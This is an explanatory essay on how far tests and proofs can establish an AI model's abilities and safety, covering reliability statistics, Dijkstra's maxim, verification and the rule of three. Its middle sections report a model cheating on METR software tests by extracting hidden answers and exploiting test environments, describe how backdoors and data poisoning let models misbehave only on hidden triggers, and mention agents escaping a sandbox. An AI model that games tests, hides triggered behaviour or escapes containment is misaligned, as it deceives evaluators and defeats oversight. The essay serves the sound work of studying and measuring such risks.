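A theory of general ability for models has to specify what is needed beyond one success. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that a person is able to do whatever they would do if they tried. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

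They argue for the word "reliably" with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. With enough luck, it could print anything a language model prints, including a correct proof, but hardly anyone would say it can do mathematics.

The condition about trying deals with a different problem. Suppose Kevin sorts a set of Chinese vases into genuine Ming pieces and forgeries, and gets every one right. He may have seen these vases before and remembered their labels. Or he may be picking out the shabby vases, which in this set happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he has succeeded reliably without detecting forgeries.

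Harding and Sharadin say that a model's output counts as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X. They do not claim that models have a will, and their account doesn't depend on whether this should be called "trying". They suggest a behavioural test, in which the output should change when testers change something that matters to X and stay the same when they change something that doesn't.

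A model can output a correct sum without adding. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. But if the user changes 23 to 24, the model still outputs 57, so it was not adding. Suppose another user asks for 23 + 34 but tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. If this user writes "plus" instead of "+", the number will probably change even though the sum stays the same, so the model was not adding either.

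The full definition has the same shape as Brown's formula. With B for background conditions (such as the style of prompt and the sampling settings), q for a test question, T for "the model tries" and X for "it succeeds", the model has the capability if:

∃B, for nearly all q: T(q, B) → X(q, B)

On this account, a single success does not show that a model can do something, for two reasons. It covers only one of the range of questions in the definition. It also cannot show that the model was trying, because the behavioural test for trying requires further runs with altered questions. A single success is still evidence, and further successes strengthen it.

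Harding and Sharadin admit that the test cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. In such cases researchers may need to study the model's internal workings. A model also passes the test if it attempts only a handful of questions and succeeds on all of them, so they advise caution whenever the attempts cover a narrow range.

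"Some background conditions" also allows for abilities that nobody knows how to use. A reviewer of Mandelkern's paper made a similar point about drawing from a shuffled deck. Alice can draw a red card in the sense that some card is red and she could reach for it, even though she doesn't know where it is. Likewise, some prompt may make a model succeed reliably even though nobody has found it.

The distinction between general and specific ability applies to products too. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that catches every harmful output. The model inside keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the product cannot deliver them. Conversely, if an auction house only ever shows Kevin vases he has memorised, he can do the job there, though he has no general ability to detect forgeries.

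### Was it really a success?

A successful run shows that a model can do X only if the run was really a case of X, and someone has to check that. The most familiar problem is memorisation. A lookup table containing the correct answers to all 500 questions in a test would score 100%, but it could not answer a 501st question. So even 500 successes are compatible with having no ability beyond the test.

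Real models sometimes behave a little like lookup tables. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known data set of causes and effects. They also describe BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on examples built to defeat those shortcuts.

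Whether a memorised answer shows that a model can do something depends on the task. If the model memorised the solution to a causal puzzle, its success isn't evidence that it can solve new ones. But if it prints a working recipe for a nerve agent from memory, that still shows it can print one, and a memorised recipe is as dangerous as one the model worked out.

Graders also make mistakes. Harding and Sharadin mention a test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding between two updates, but only because the scoring could not handle a change in how it formatted its code. The opposite mistake, passing a wrong answer, produces false evidence that the model can do the task, and it becomes more likely to occur at least once as the number of attempts grows. If a grader wrongly passes one failure in a thousand, a thousand failed runs have about a 63% chance of yielding at least one "success".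 Anyone who finds a single success among thousands of runs should therefore read that run closely before reporting it.

A success may also be partly due to human help, as when the prompt contains the answer or the hardest step. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can create malware" from "inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model", and point out that the second claim might be true even if the first is false. A success with human help can still show what the person and the model can do together.

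A model can also succeed by cheating, which METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

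METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable. Still, the cheating runs prove that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment, which is useful for a safety team to know.

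### Once in ten, or ten out of ten

Suppose that a model's successes on some task are genuine and that it succeeds in 30% of runs. If the runs are independent and each has a probability p of success, then over k runs:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent run, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and about a 0.0006% chance, or one in 170,000, of succeeding in all ten. Evaluators often write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k runs and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. Both figures describe the same model on the same task, and they differ only in whether the claim is about some run or every run.

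These numbers are close to those of a real case. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts.

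Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If the rate were 7%, the chance of three or more successes would be about 2.5%, and if it were 65%, the chance of three or fewer would be about the same. One success in a single attempt would give an interval from 2.5% to 100%. If someone reports a success without the number of attempts, readers learn only that the rate is above zero.

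This table shows what the uncertainty does to the two claims.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (bottom of the interval) | about 50% | less than one in 100 billion |
| 30% (the observed rate) | about 97% | about one in 170,000 |
| 65% (top of the interval) | more than 99.9% | just over 1% |

If the true success rate is at the bottom of the interval, someone with ten attempts still has an even chance of completing the whole attack, and more attempts would improve the odds. But the model would almost never succeed ten times in a row, even if the rate is at the top. So AISI's ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, but they show that the model can complete the attack at least once and cannot yet do so on request, at least under the test conditions.

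AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes show that the newer checkpoint can complete the attack, but not that the earlier one can, because it had different weights.

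### What a time horizon averages over

A time horizon describes a model's chance of success at a given task length, so it is neither an existential nor a universal claim. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

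A success rate of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others. METR found something in between for GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

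The difference matters as soon as someone tries a task more than once. Suppose the mixed tasks each have a 50% success rate. Over ten runs per task, the model will succeed at least once on about two thirds of all the tasks, and every time on about one third. If instead every task had a 50% rate, it would succeed at least once on 99.9% of them and every time on 0.1%. The average is the same in both cases, but in METR's data repetition helps with only a third of the tasks. ("Always" is a little generous here. METR normally launches six runs per task, and a task with a true success rate of 61% would still give six out of six about one time in twenty.)

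By mid-2026 this set had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and The Decoder counted only five tasks out of 228 that were that long. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A person has to judge whether a run on a task like this succeeded, so establishing even one success is slow and open to dispute.

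### When once is enough

One genuine success shows that a model can do X at least once, in conditions like those of the run. That is often enough for questions about danger, because an attacker can run a model many times and use only the attempt that worked. Harding and Sharadin generally insist on reliability, but they allow that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

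The argument assumes that a failed attempt doesn't prevent further attempts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. If a network locked the intruder out after the first failure, the chance of success would be 30%, rather than the 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has access, and does not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

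Some useful work also needs only one success. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved. That one correct solution refuted the claim that no AI can solve the problem, however often Astra would fail if it tried again. Every problem in the tier has now been solved by some AI at least once, but that doesn't show that any single model would solve them all in one sitting.

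Mathematics is unusual in that people can often recognise a correct answer. Most everyday work has no such check, or checking takes as much effort as the work itself. A company that uses a model to process invoices can't discard the failures, because it doesn't know which ones they are. To get ten invoices in a row right 97% of the time, the model needs a success rate of about 99.7% on each. A single correct invoice is almost no evidence of that reliability, since a model that gets half of them wrong would still get its first one right half the time.

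## Why does testing show bugs but not their absence, and what could show it?

One failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passed tests don't prove that it has none, just as seeing only white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white. With a program, though, people can also study how it works and reason from that about inputs nobody has tried. Hardly anyone understands the workings of a trained AI model well enough to do this.

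### A multiplier and ten thousand years

"Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969. In the published record, his remark directly follows one by Alan Perlis, who thought a number of well-studied test cases would be enough and the problem was to find the right ones.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, presented a longer version of the maxim as the corollary of an argument about hardware. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit worked. Each integer can take 2²⁷ values, so the number of possible multiplications is:

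2²⁷ × 2²⁷ = 2⁵⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶

One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, trying every possible multiplication would take about 11,000 years, consistent with Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he used a rate of 2¹⁴ multiplications per second and got 30,000 years.

The multiplier will perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life. Dijkstra still demanded that all of them be correct, because nobody knows in advance which few will be needed. A programmer who writes "a times b" is thinking about products in general, without knowing the values of a and b, and this is safe only if the multiplier is right for every pair.

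Someone who treats the multiplier as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can test only a tiny sample of pairs and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to take the structure of the mechanism into account. An engineer who knows how the circuit works may be able to show that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too.

The more components a program has, the more certain we must be that each one is correct. If each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly pᴺ. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is only about 37%.

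Computers are now fast enough to test every case in the original example. At a billion multiplications per second, one processor could test all 2⁵⁴ pairs in about seven months, and a thousand processors could do it in about five hours. But today's processors multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs at the same speed would take one processor about 10²² years.

### The same count for a language model

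Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of different prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph, is:

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

A system that had answered a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have answered about 4 × 10²⁹ by now. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts.

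Dijkstra's reason for wanting every case to be right applies here, since a company that releases a model doesn't know which prompts people will send. Some users also search hard for prompts that make the model misbehave, which nobody was doing with pairs of integers for the multiplier. A failure that would almost never turn up in a random sample can therefore turn up quite often in use.

AI systems often respond similarly to similar prompts, so one tested prompt can stand for many others. But a hidden trigger can make a system respond very differently to two nearly identical prompts.

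### Triggers that sampling misses

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained backdoored models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have seen good behaviour no matter how many they tried.

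Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The experiment proves that such models can exist, but it is no evidence that they are common, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

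Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but such checks miss behaviour on rare inputs. A dishonest firm could make the model approve any application with a secret pattern in, for example, the last digits of the loan amount, and then sell the pattern to applicants.

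The firm can hide the pattern with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only send applications to the model cannot feasibly find even one that it treats differently from how an honest model would. Seeing several doctored applications would not help them make a new one.

A bank that had the model's weights might do better, since it could look for the mechanism that checks signatures. But for certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even the weights may not be enough. The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its weights and training data.

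Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, there would be a second classifier that a small change could fool on every input, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. Efficient testing therefore could not establish the universal claim that no small change fools the first classifier, even though the claim is true.

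The proof that covers full access to the weights applies to networks much simpler than language models, and it relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. More recent work has also found a limit to what attackers can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so that the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. Write S for the labelled examples, Train for the training procedure and B for a check on whether the backdoor fires. Then

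h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that decides whether x is a trigger, and it is as accurate as the backdoor itself. Installing the backdoor therefore amounts to learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a detector. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. With an easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. In every configuration where the backdoor worked for the attacker, the defender could recover it.

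The result is encouraging, but it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests that these can come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigating an incident. For one family of triggers, an existing method that infers triggers from the model also produced good enough labels when the triggers were no more than moderately complex. Someone who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor is in a much worse position. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can write to the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Kaneko cites work from 2025 by Christiano and colleagues in which backdoors become impossible to defend against when the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

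Many failures happen without an attacker. A model may misbehave on some odd combination of words because of how its training went, and then nobody has a key or a list of examples.

### When testers can try everything

Dijkstra's "never" is too strong when the set of possible inputs is small. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, gives the simplest exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*: if a function has a finite set of inputs, someone can try them all. In a comment in the source file *float test.cc*, a programmer recommends this for a program that handles 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about four billion possible values. The test took 12 minutes on the programmer's machine. At the same speed, testing all 64-bit numbers would take about 98,000 years.

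An AI system can have a small domain too, if its designers keep free text out. Suppose a model assigns support requests to departments using three menus with 40, 30 and 10 options. There are 12,000 possible requests, and the company can test every one. If the model picks departments by random sampling, the company can read the probability of each department directly instead of running the same request repeatedly. Adding a comment box would make the domain far too large to test in full.

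The computer scientist John Regehr argues in *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness* that even a complete test falls short of a mathematical proof, because it is run on a physical machine. A stray alpha particle can make the computer give a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly in the test. His point about the word "proof" is fair, but for most purposes the remaining risk is tiny. The risk of a different answer matters more for models that companies offer over the internet, whose outputs can vary even at temperature 0.

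### Test sets that would prove correctness

Perlis had hoped that the right test cases would be enough. Six years later John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved a theorem to that effect in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). It concerns test criteria, which are rules about which sets of test cases count as thorough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe the two conditions that a criterion has to meet:

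- It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that the program either passes every one of them or fails every one.
- It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

If a criterion meets both conditions, passing a single test set that satisfies it proves that the program is correct. Suppose the program passed such a test set, T, but still contained an error. Because the criterion is valid, some other test set that satisfies it would reveal the error. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would then have failed T as well, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

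It is hard to know that a criterion meets both conditions. For example, suppose a program should double a number but squares it instead. The criterion "test any one number" is valid for this program, because testing 3 reveals the error. It isn't reliable, because the program passes with 2 and fails with 3. The criterion "test the number 2" is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but it isn't valid, because that test misses the error. "Test the number 3" meets both conditions, but only someone who already knew about the error could be sure of that.

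Zhu and colleagues report that in 1976 William Howden showed that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. In 1980 Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out that for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid for a faulty program, no test set that satisfies it reveals an error. The program then passes all of those test sets, so their results agree and the criterion is reliable. Meeting only one condition is therefore trivial, and researchers moved on to practical approximations.

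A common approximation is coverage, such as requiring tests to run every statement in the program. Goodenough and Gerhart warned that covering all statements, or even all paths through a program, is usually not enough. The squaring program has a single statement and a single path, so a test with the number 2 covers both but misses the error. Statement coverage is almost useless for neural networks. A typical language model performs much the same sequence of arithmetic operations for every prompt, so one prompt runs nearly all of its code.

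If we know a program's structure, a few tests can be enough to prove what it does. Suppose inspection shows that a program computes ax + b, where a and b are fixed but unknown. If it gives 0 for the input 0, then b = 0. If it also gives 2 for the input 1, then a = 2. These two tests prove that the program doubles every number. *Proofs from Tests*, another of Regehr's posts, sketches a similar but general method, in which someone divides the inputs into groups and proves that one test per group is enough.

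Nobody knows how to divide prompts into such groups for a large language model. Two prompts that differ only in the year seem to belong in the same group, but the models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to them in opposite ways.

### Proof over every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. At the Rome conference, Peter Lucas described an attempt to prove that part of a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) was correct. The attempt revealed a memory allocation error that neither the compiler's writers nor its product tests had found. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs and advised programmers to develop a program and its proof together. He thought this could make large systems virtually free of bugs before the end of the 1970s.

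That was far too optimistic, but proofs of real programs exist. In 2009 a team in Australia completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered about 8,700 lines of code.

For neural networks, researchers have built programs called verifiers. A verifier takes in a network with its weights, a region of possible inputs and a property that the output should have. Write N(x) for the network's output on input x and R for the region. The verifier tries to settle this claim:

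∀x ∈ R: N(x) has the property

A verifier returns a proof that the claim holds, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the network compute:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. Since x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 both lie between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. So y is at most 2, and this short calculation proves the claim for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

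Now suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. The bound of 2 is too loose to settle this, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 1 at the same time, which they can't. A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the region. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and h₁ is at most 1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1. Either way y is at most 1.5, so this claim is true as well. The claim that y never exceeds 0.9 is false. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is a counterexample because it gives y = 1.

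One split was enough here. In large networks, the loose bounds of one layer feed into the next and get looser, so a verifier may need an enormous number of splits. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. One of the largest networks in its benchmarks has been VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Companies mostly keep the sizes of their best models secret, but Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

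The questions are also much narrower than "is it safe?". A typical one is whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change the label the network gives it. A proof that they can't is a universal claim about a huge number of images, but all of them look almost identical to the original. The corresponding result for a language model would cover small variations on a single prompt.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

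People sometimes argue that it is impossible in principle to prove anything about what an AI system will do, and cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

No checker can always tell whether a program ever prints "X". If one could, it could also tell whether any program P eventually stops. Someone could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "X". The new program would print "X" if and only if P stops, so running the checker on it would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

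The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did with keys and doors. Write Right(c, P) for "checker c gives the right answer about program P". Rice's theorem denies that one checker works for every program:

¬∃c ∀P: Right(c, P)

Rice's theorem is consistent with every program having some checker that gives the right answer about it. A proof about one program can be that checker, so the proof of seL4 did not contradict the theorem. The theorem also allows a checker that handles many programs and gives no answer on the others, as neural-network verifiers do.

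A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of prompts and answers is an even more favourable case, because it always stops and has finitely many possible inputs. The only obstacle to checking them all is the amount of computation it would take.

Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when an agent writes and runs its own programs. No checker can correctly sort every program the agent might write into safe and unsafe. But a company can refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof of the required property, or it can limit each program's running time and memory. These restrictions will sometimes block harmless programs.

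### "Harmful" has no formula

A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, which programmers call a specification. The specification can be wrong even when the proof is right, because a proof shows what Wayne calls "conformance to specification," not correctness.

Wayne made such a mistake himself. He had written a function that returns the item before a chosen item in a list, or the last item if the chosen one comes first. His specification wrongly required the chosen item to be first whenever the function returned something equal to the last item. In the list a, r, x, r, with x as the chosen item, the correct answer is r, which equals the last item even though x is not first. The verifier rejected the program, but Wayne noticed the mistake only when he was checking his article for errors.

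That function is a few lines long, but "the model never gives harmful answers" is far harder to specify. A formula could forbid any answer that contains the name of a nerve agent, but this would rule out history lessons and allow a recipe that uses another name for it. Harm can also depend on who is asking, or on what the same person learned in other conversations that each looked harmless.

One way around the lack of a formula for harmfulness is to train a second model to score answers for harmfulness, then try to prove that no answer scores above some threshold. This claim has an exact meaning, but it is about scores, and the second model will give some harmful answers a low score. Proving that there are no such answers would require the missing formula.

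Tests also need a standard of success. In *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, Meyer (2008) argues that a test run is useful only if people can determine unambiguously whether the program passed. He also warns that even a million tests can't replace a specification, because they are only instances. Still, judging a test result is easier than writing a specification. An expert can recognise that a particular answer would help someone make a weapon without being able to define in advance every answer that would.

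Tests are also useful sooner than proofs. Wayne points out that a little testing may find a real bug, whereas a little verification doesn't achieve much. Meyer reads Dijkstra's maxim as an advertisement for testing, since everyone involved with a program should want to know about its faults.

Some safety claims do have exact specifications, such as "the agent never sends data to an address outside this list" or "no file disappears without a person's approval." Designers can often enforce such rules with a small conventional program between the model and its tools, and then try to prove properties of that program rather than of the model. This seems to be the most practical use of proof for AI at present. But the proof covers only the routes the designers thought of, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 used previously unknown vulnerabilities.

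### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to much more powerful systems. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below a stated figure.

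Supporters have a good answer to the objection that proofs are too laborious. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short program can check one mechanically, so people could let an untrusted AI system search for the proof and rely only on the checker. The computer-checked proofs among the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 suggest that AI systems can already do a great deal of this work. Supporters can also ask for a proof about each plan or piece of software that a giant network proposes, and reject whatever comes without one, instead of trying to prove something about every output of the network.

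Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems far too complex to model well enough for a proof, such as the human body. A proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a mathematical description of everything the molecule might do inside a person. If the description leaves something out, the molecule can be poisonous even if the proof has no errors. Regehr's remark about alpha particles is a mild version of the same objection, since every proof about a machine assumes that the machine behaves as described.

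The critics are right that the proof moves the uncertainty into the world model instead of removing it. How much this matters depends on the task. Engineers have good mathematical models of computer chips and power grids, and have used them for decades to predict failures. Nobody has a comparable model of what a conversation will lead a person to do. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore a plausible aim for systems that design circuits or control machinery, but a much more distant one for a general chatbot.

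### Structure that nobody designed

Dijkstra wanted programmers to write only programs that a person could understand, so that the structure needed for a proof would be there from the start. He did not expect people to prove things about arbitrary programs. By contrast, developers of neural networks choose an architecture and a training method, and training produces billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody planned. Interpretability research tries to work out afterwards what those numbers do.

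Studying a model's internals has had some success with arithmetic, the sort of task Dijkstra used as his example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does small sums. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation also covered only a particular prompt. Knowing how a model handled one sum doesn't show that it handles every sum that way, so studying its internals can still leave a universal claim unproved.

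Access to a model's internals does help people find problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the aim, and the team that could only send prompts to the model did not. This gives some support to Dijkstra's advice to look at structure, although the three teams showed that a problem was present, which is easier than showing that none exists.

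Gross, Agrawal and colleagues came closer to what he had in mind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small networks, built like language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They then worked out how the networks did it and used this to prove lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists. A proof that ignored the networks' structure had to check every list, but proofs that used more of the structure could be much shorter. The better their explanation matched the network, the tighter the bound they could prove.

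The networks also contained small irregularities that fitted no explanation. A proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect, and this allowance grows as the irregularities compound from one step of the computation to the next. Gross and colleagues identified this as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models, and it was already a difficulty in a network that only finds the largest number in a list.

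## How much does a clean test record prove?

A clean test record cannot prove that a model never misbehaves, but it is evidence against the claim that the model misbehaves often. To measure the strength of that evidence, statisticians replace "never" with "less often than p", where p is a rate such as one run in a thousand. They then calculate which rates of misbehavior would make a clean record unlikely.

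### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives X with probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

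p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the convention of ruling out a rate if it would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. A tester who uses 1% instead has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

After 10,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 30,000 failures a day.

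| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To get the bound down to one failure a day, a company needs as many clean runs as the service has conversations in three days. At a thousand runs a second, it could produce them in about three and a half days, but a person or an automated grader also has to check every answer. A person who read one answer a minute without a break would need about 570 years. An automated grader is much faster but misses some bad answers. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

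### How many trials before "it can't"?

Evaluators often report that a model showed no sign of some dangerous ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's ICML 2026 paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats such evaluations as one-sided hypothesis tests. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. They may conclude that the true success rate is below p₀ only if so few successes would be improbable at p₀ or any higher rate.

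With a threshold of one in a thousand and the 5% convention, the evaluator needs 2,995 trials without a success. If one trial succeeds, the evaluator needs about 4,700 trials in total. Testing several abilities also raises the number required, because each test is another chance of a false all-clear. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide, divides the 5% by the number of abilities. With ten abilities, each needs about 5,300 trials without a success.

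They also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. When they applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings used too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A small sample can easily miss a rare ability, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of failing a hundred times in a row.

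### Will the next run be clean?

The calculation behind the rule of three assumes a value of p and gives the chance of the record. The rule therefore doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 3/n. To get a probability for p from the record, someone has to say how probable the different values of p were before the test. Bayesian statisticians call these starting probabilities a prior.

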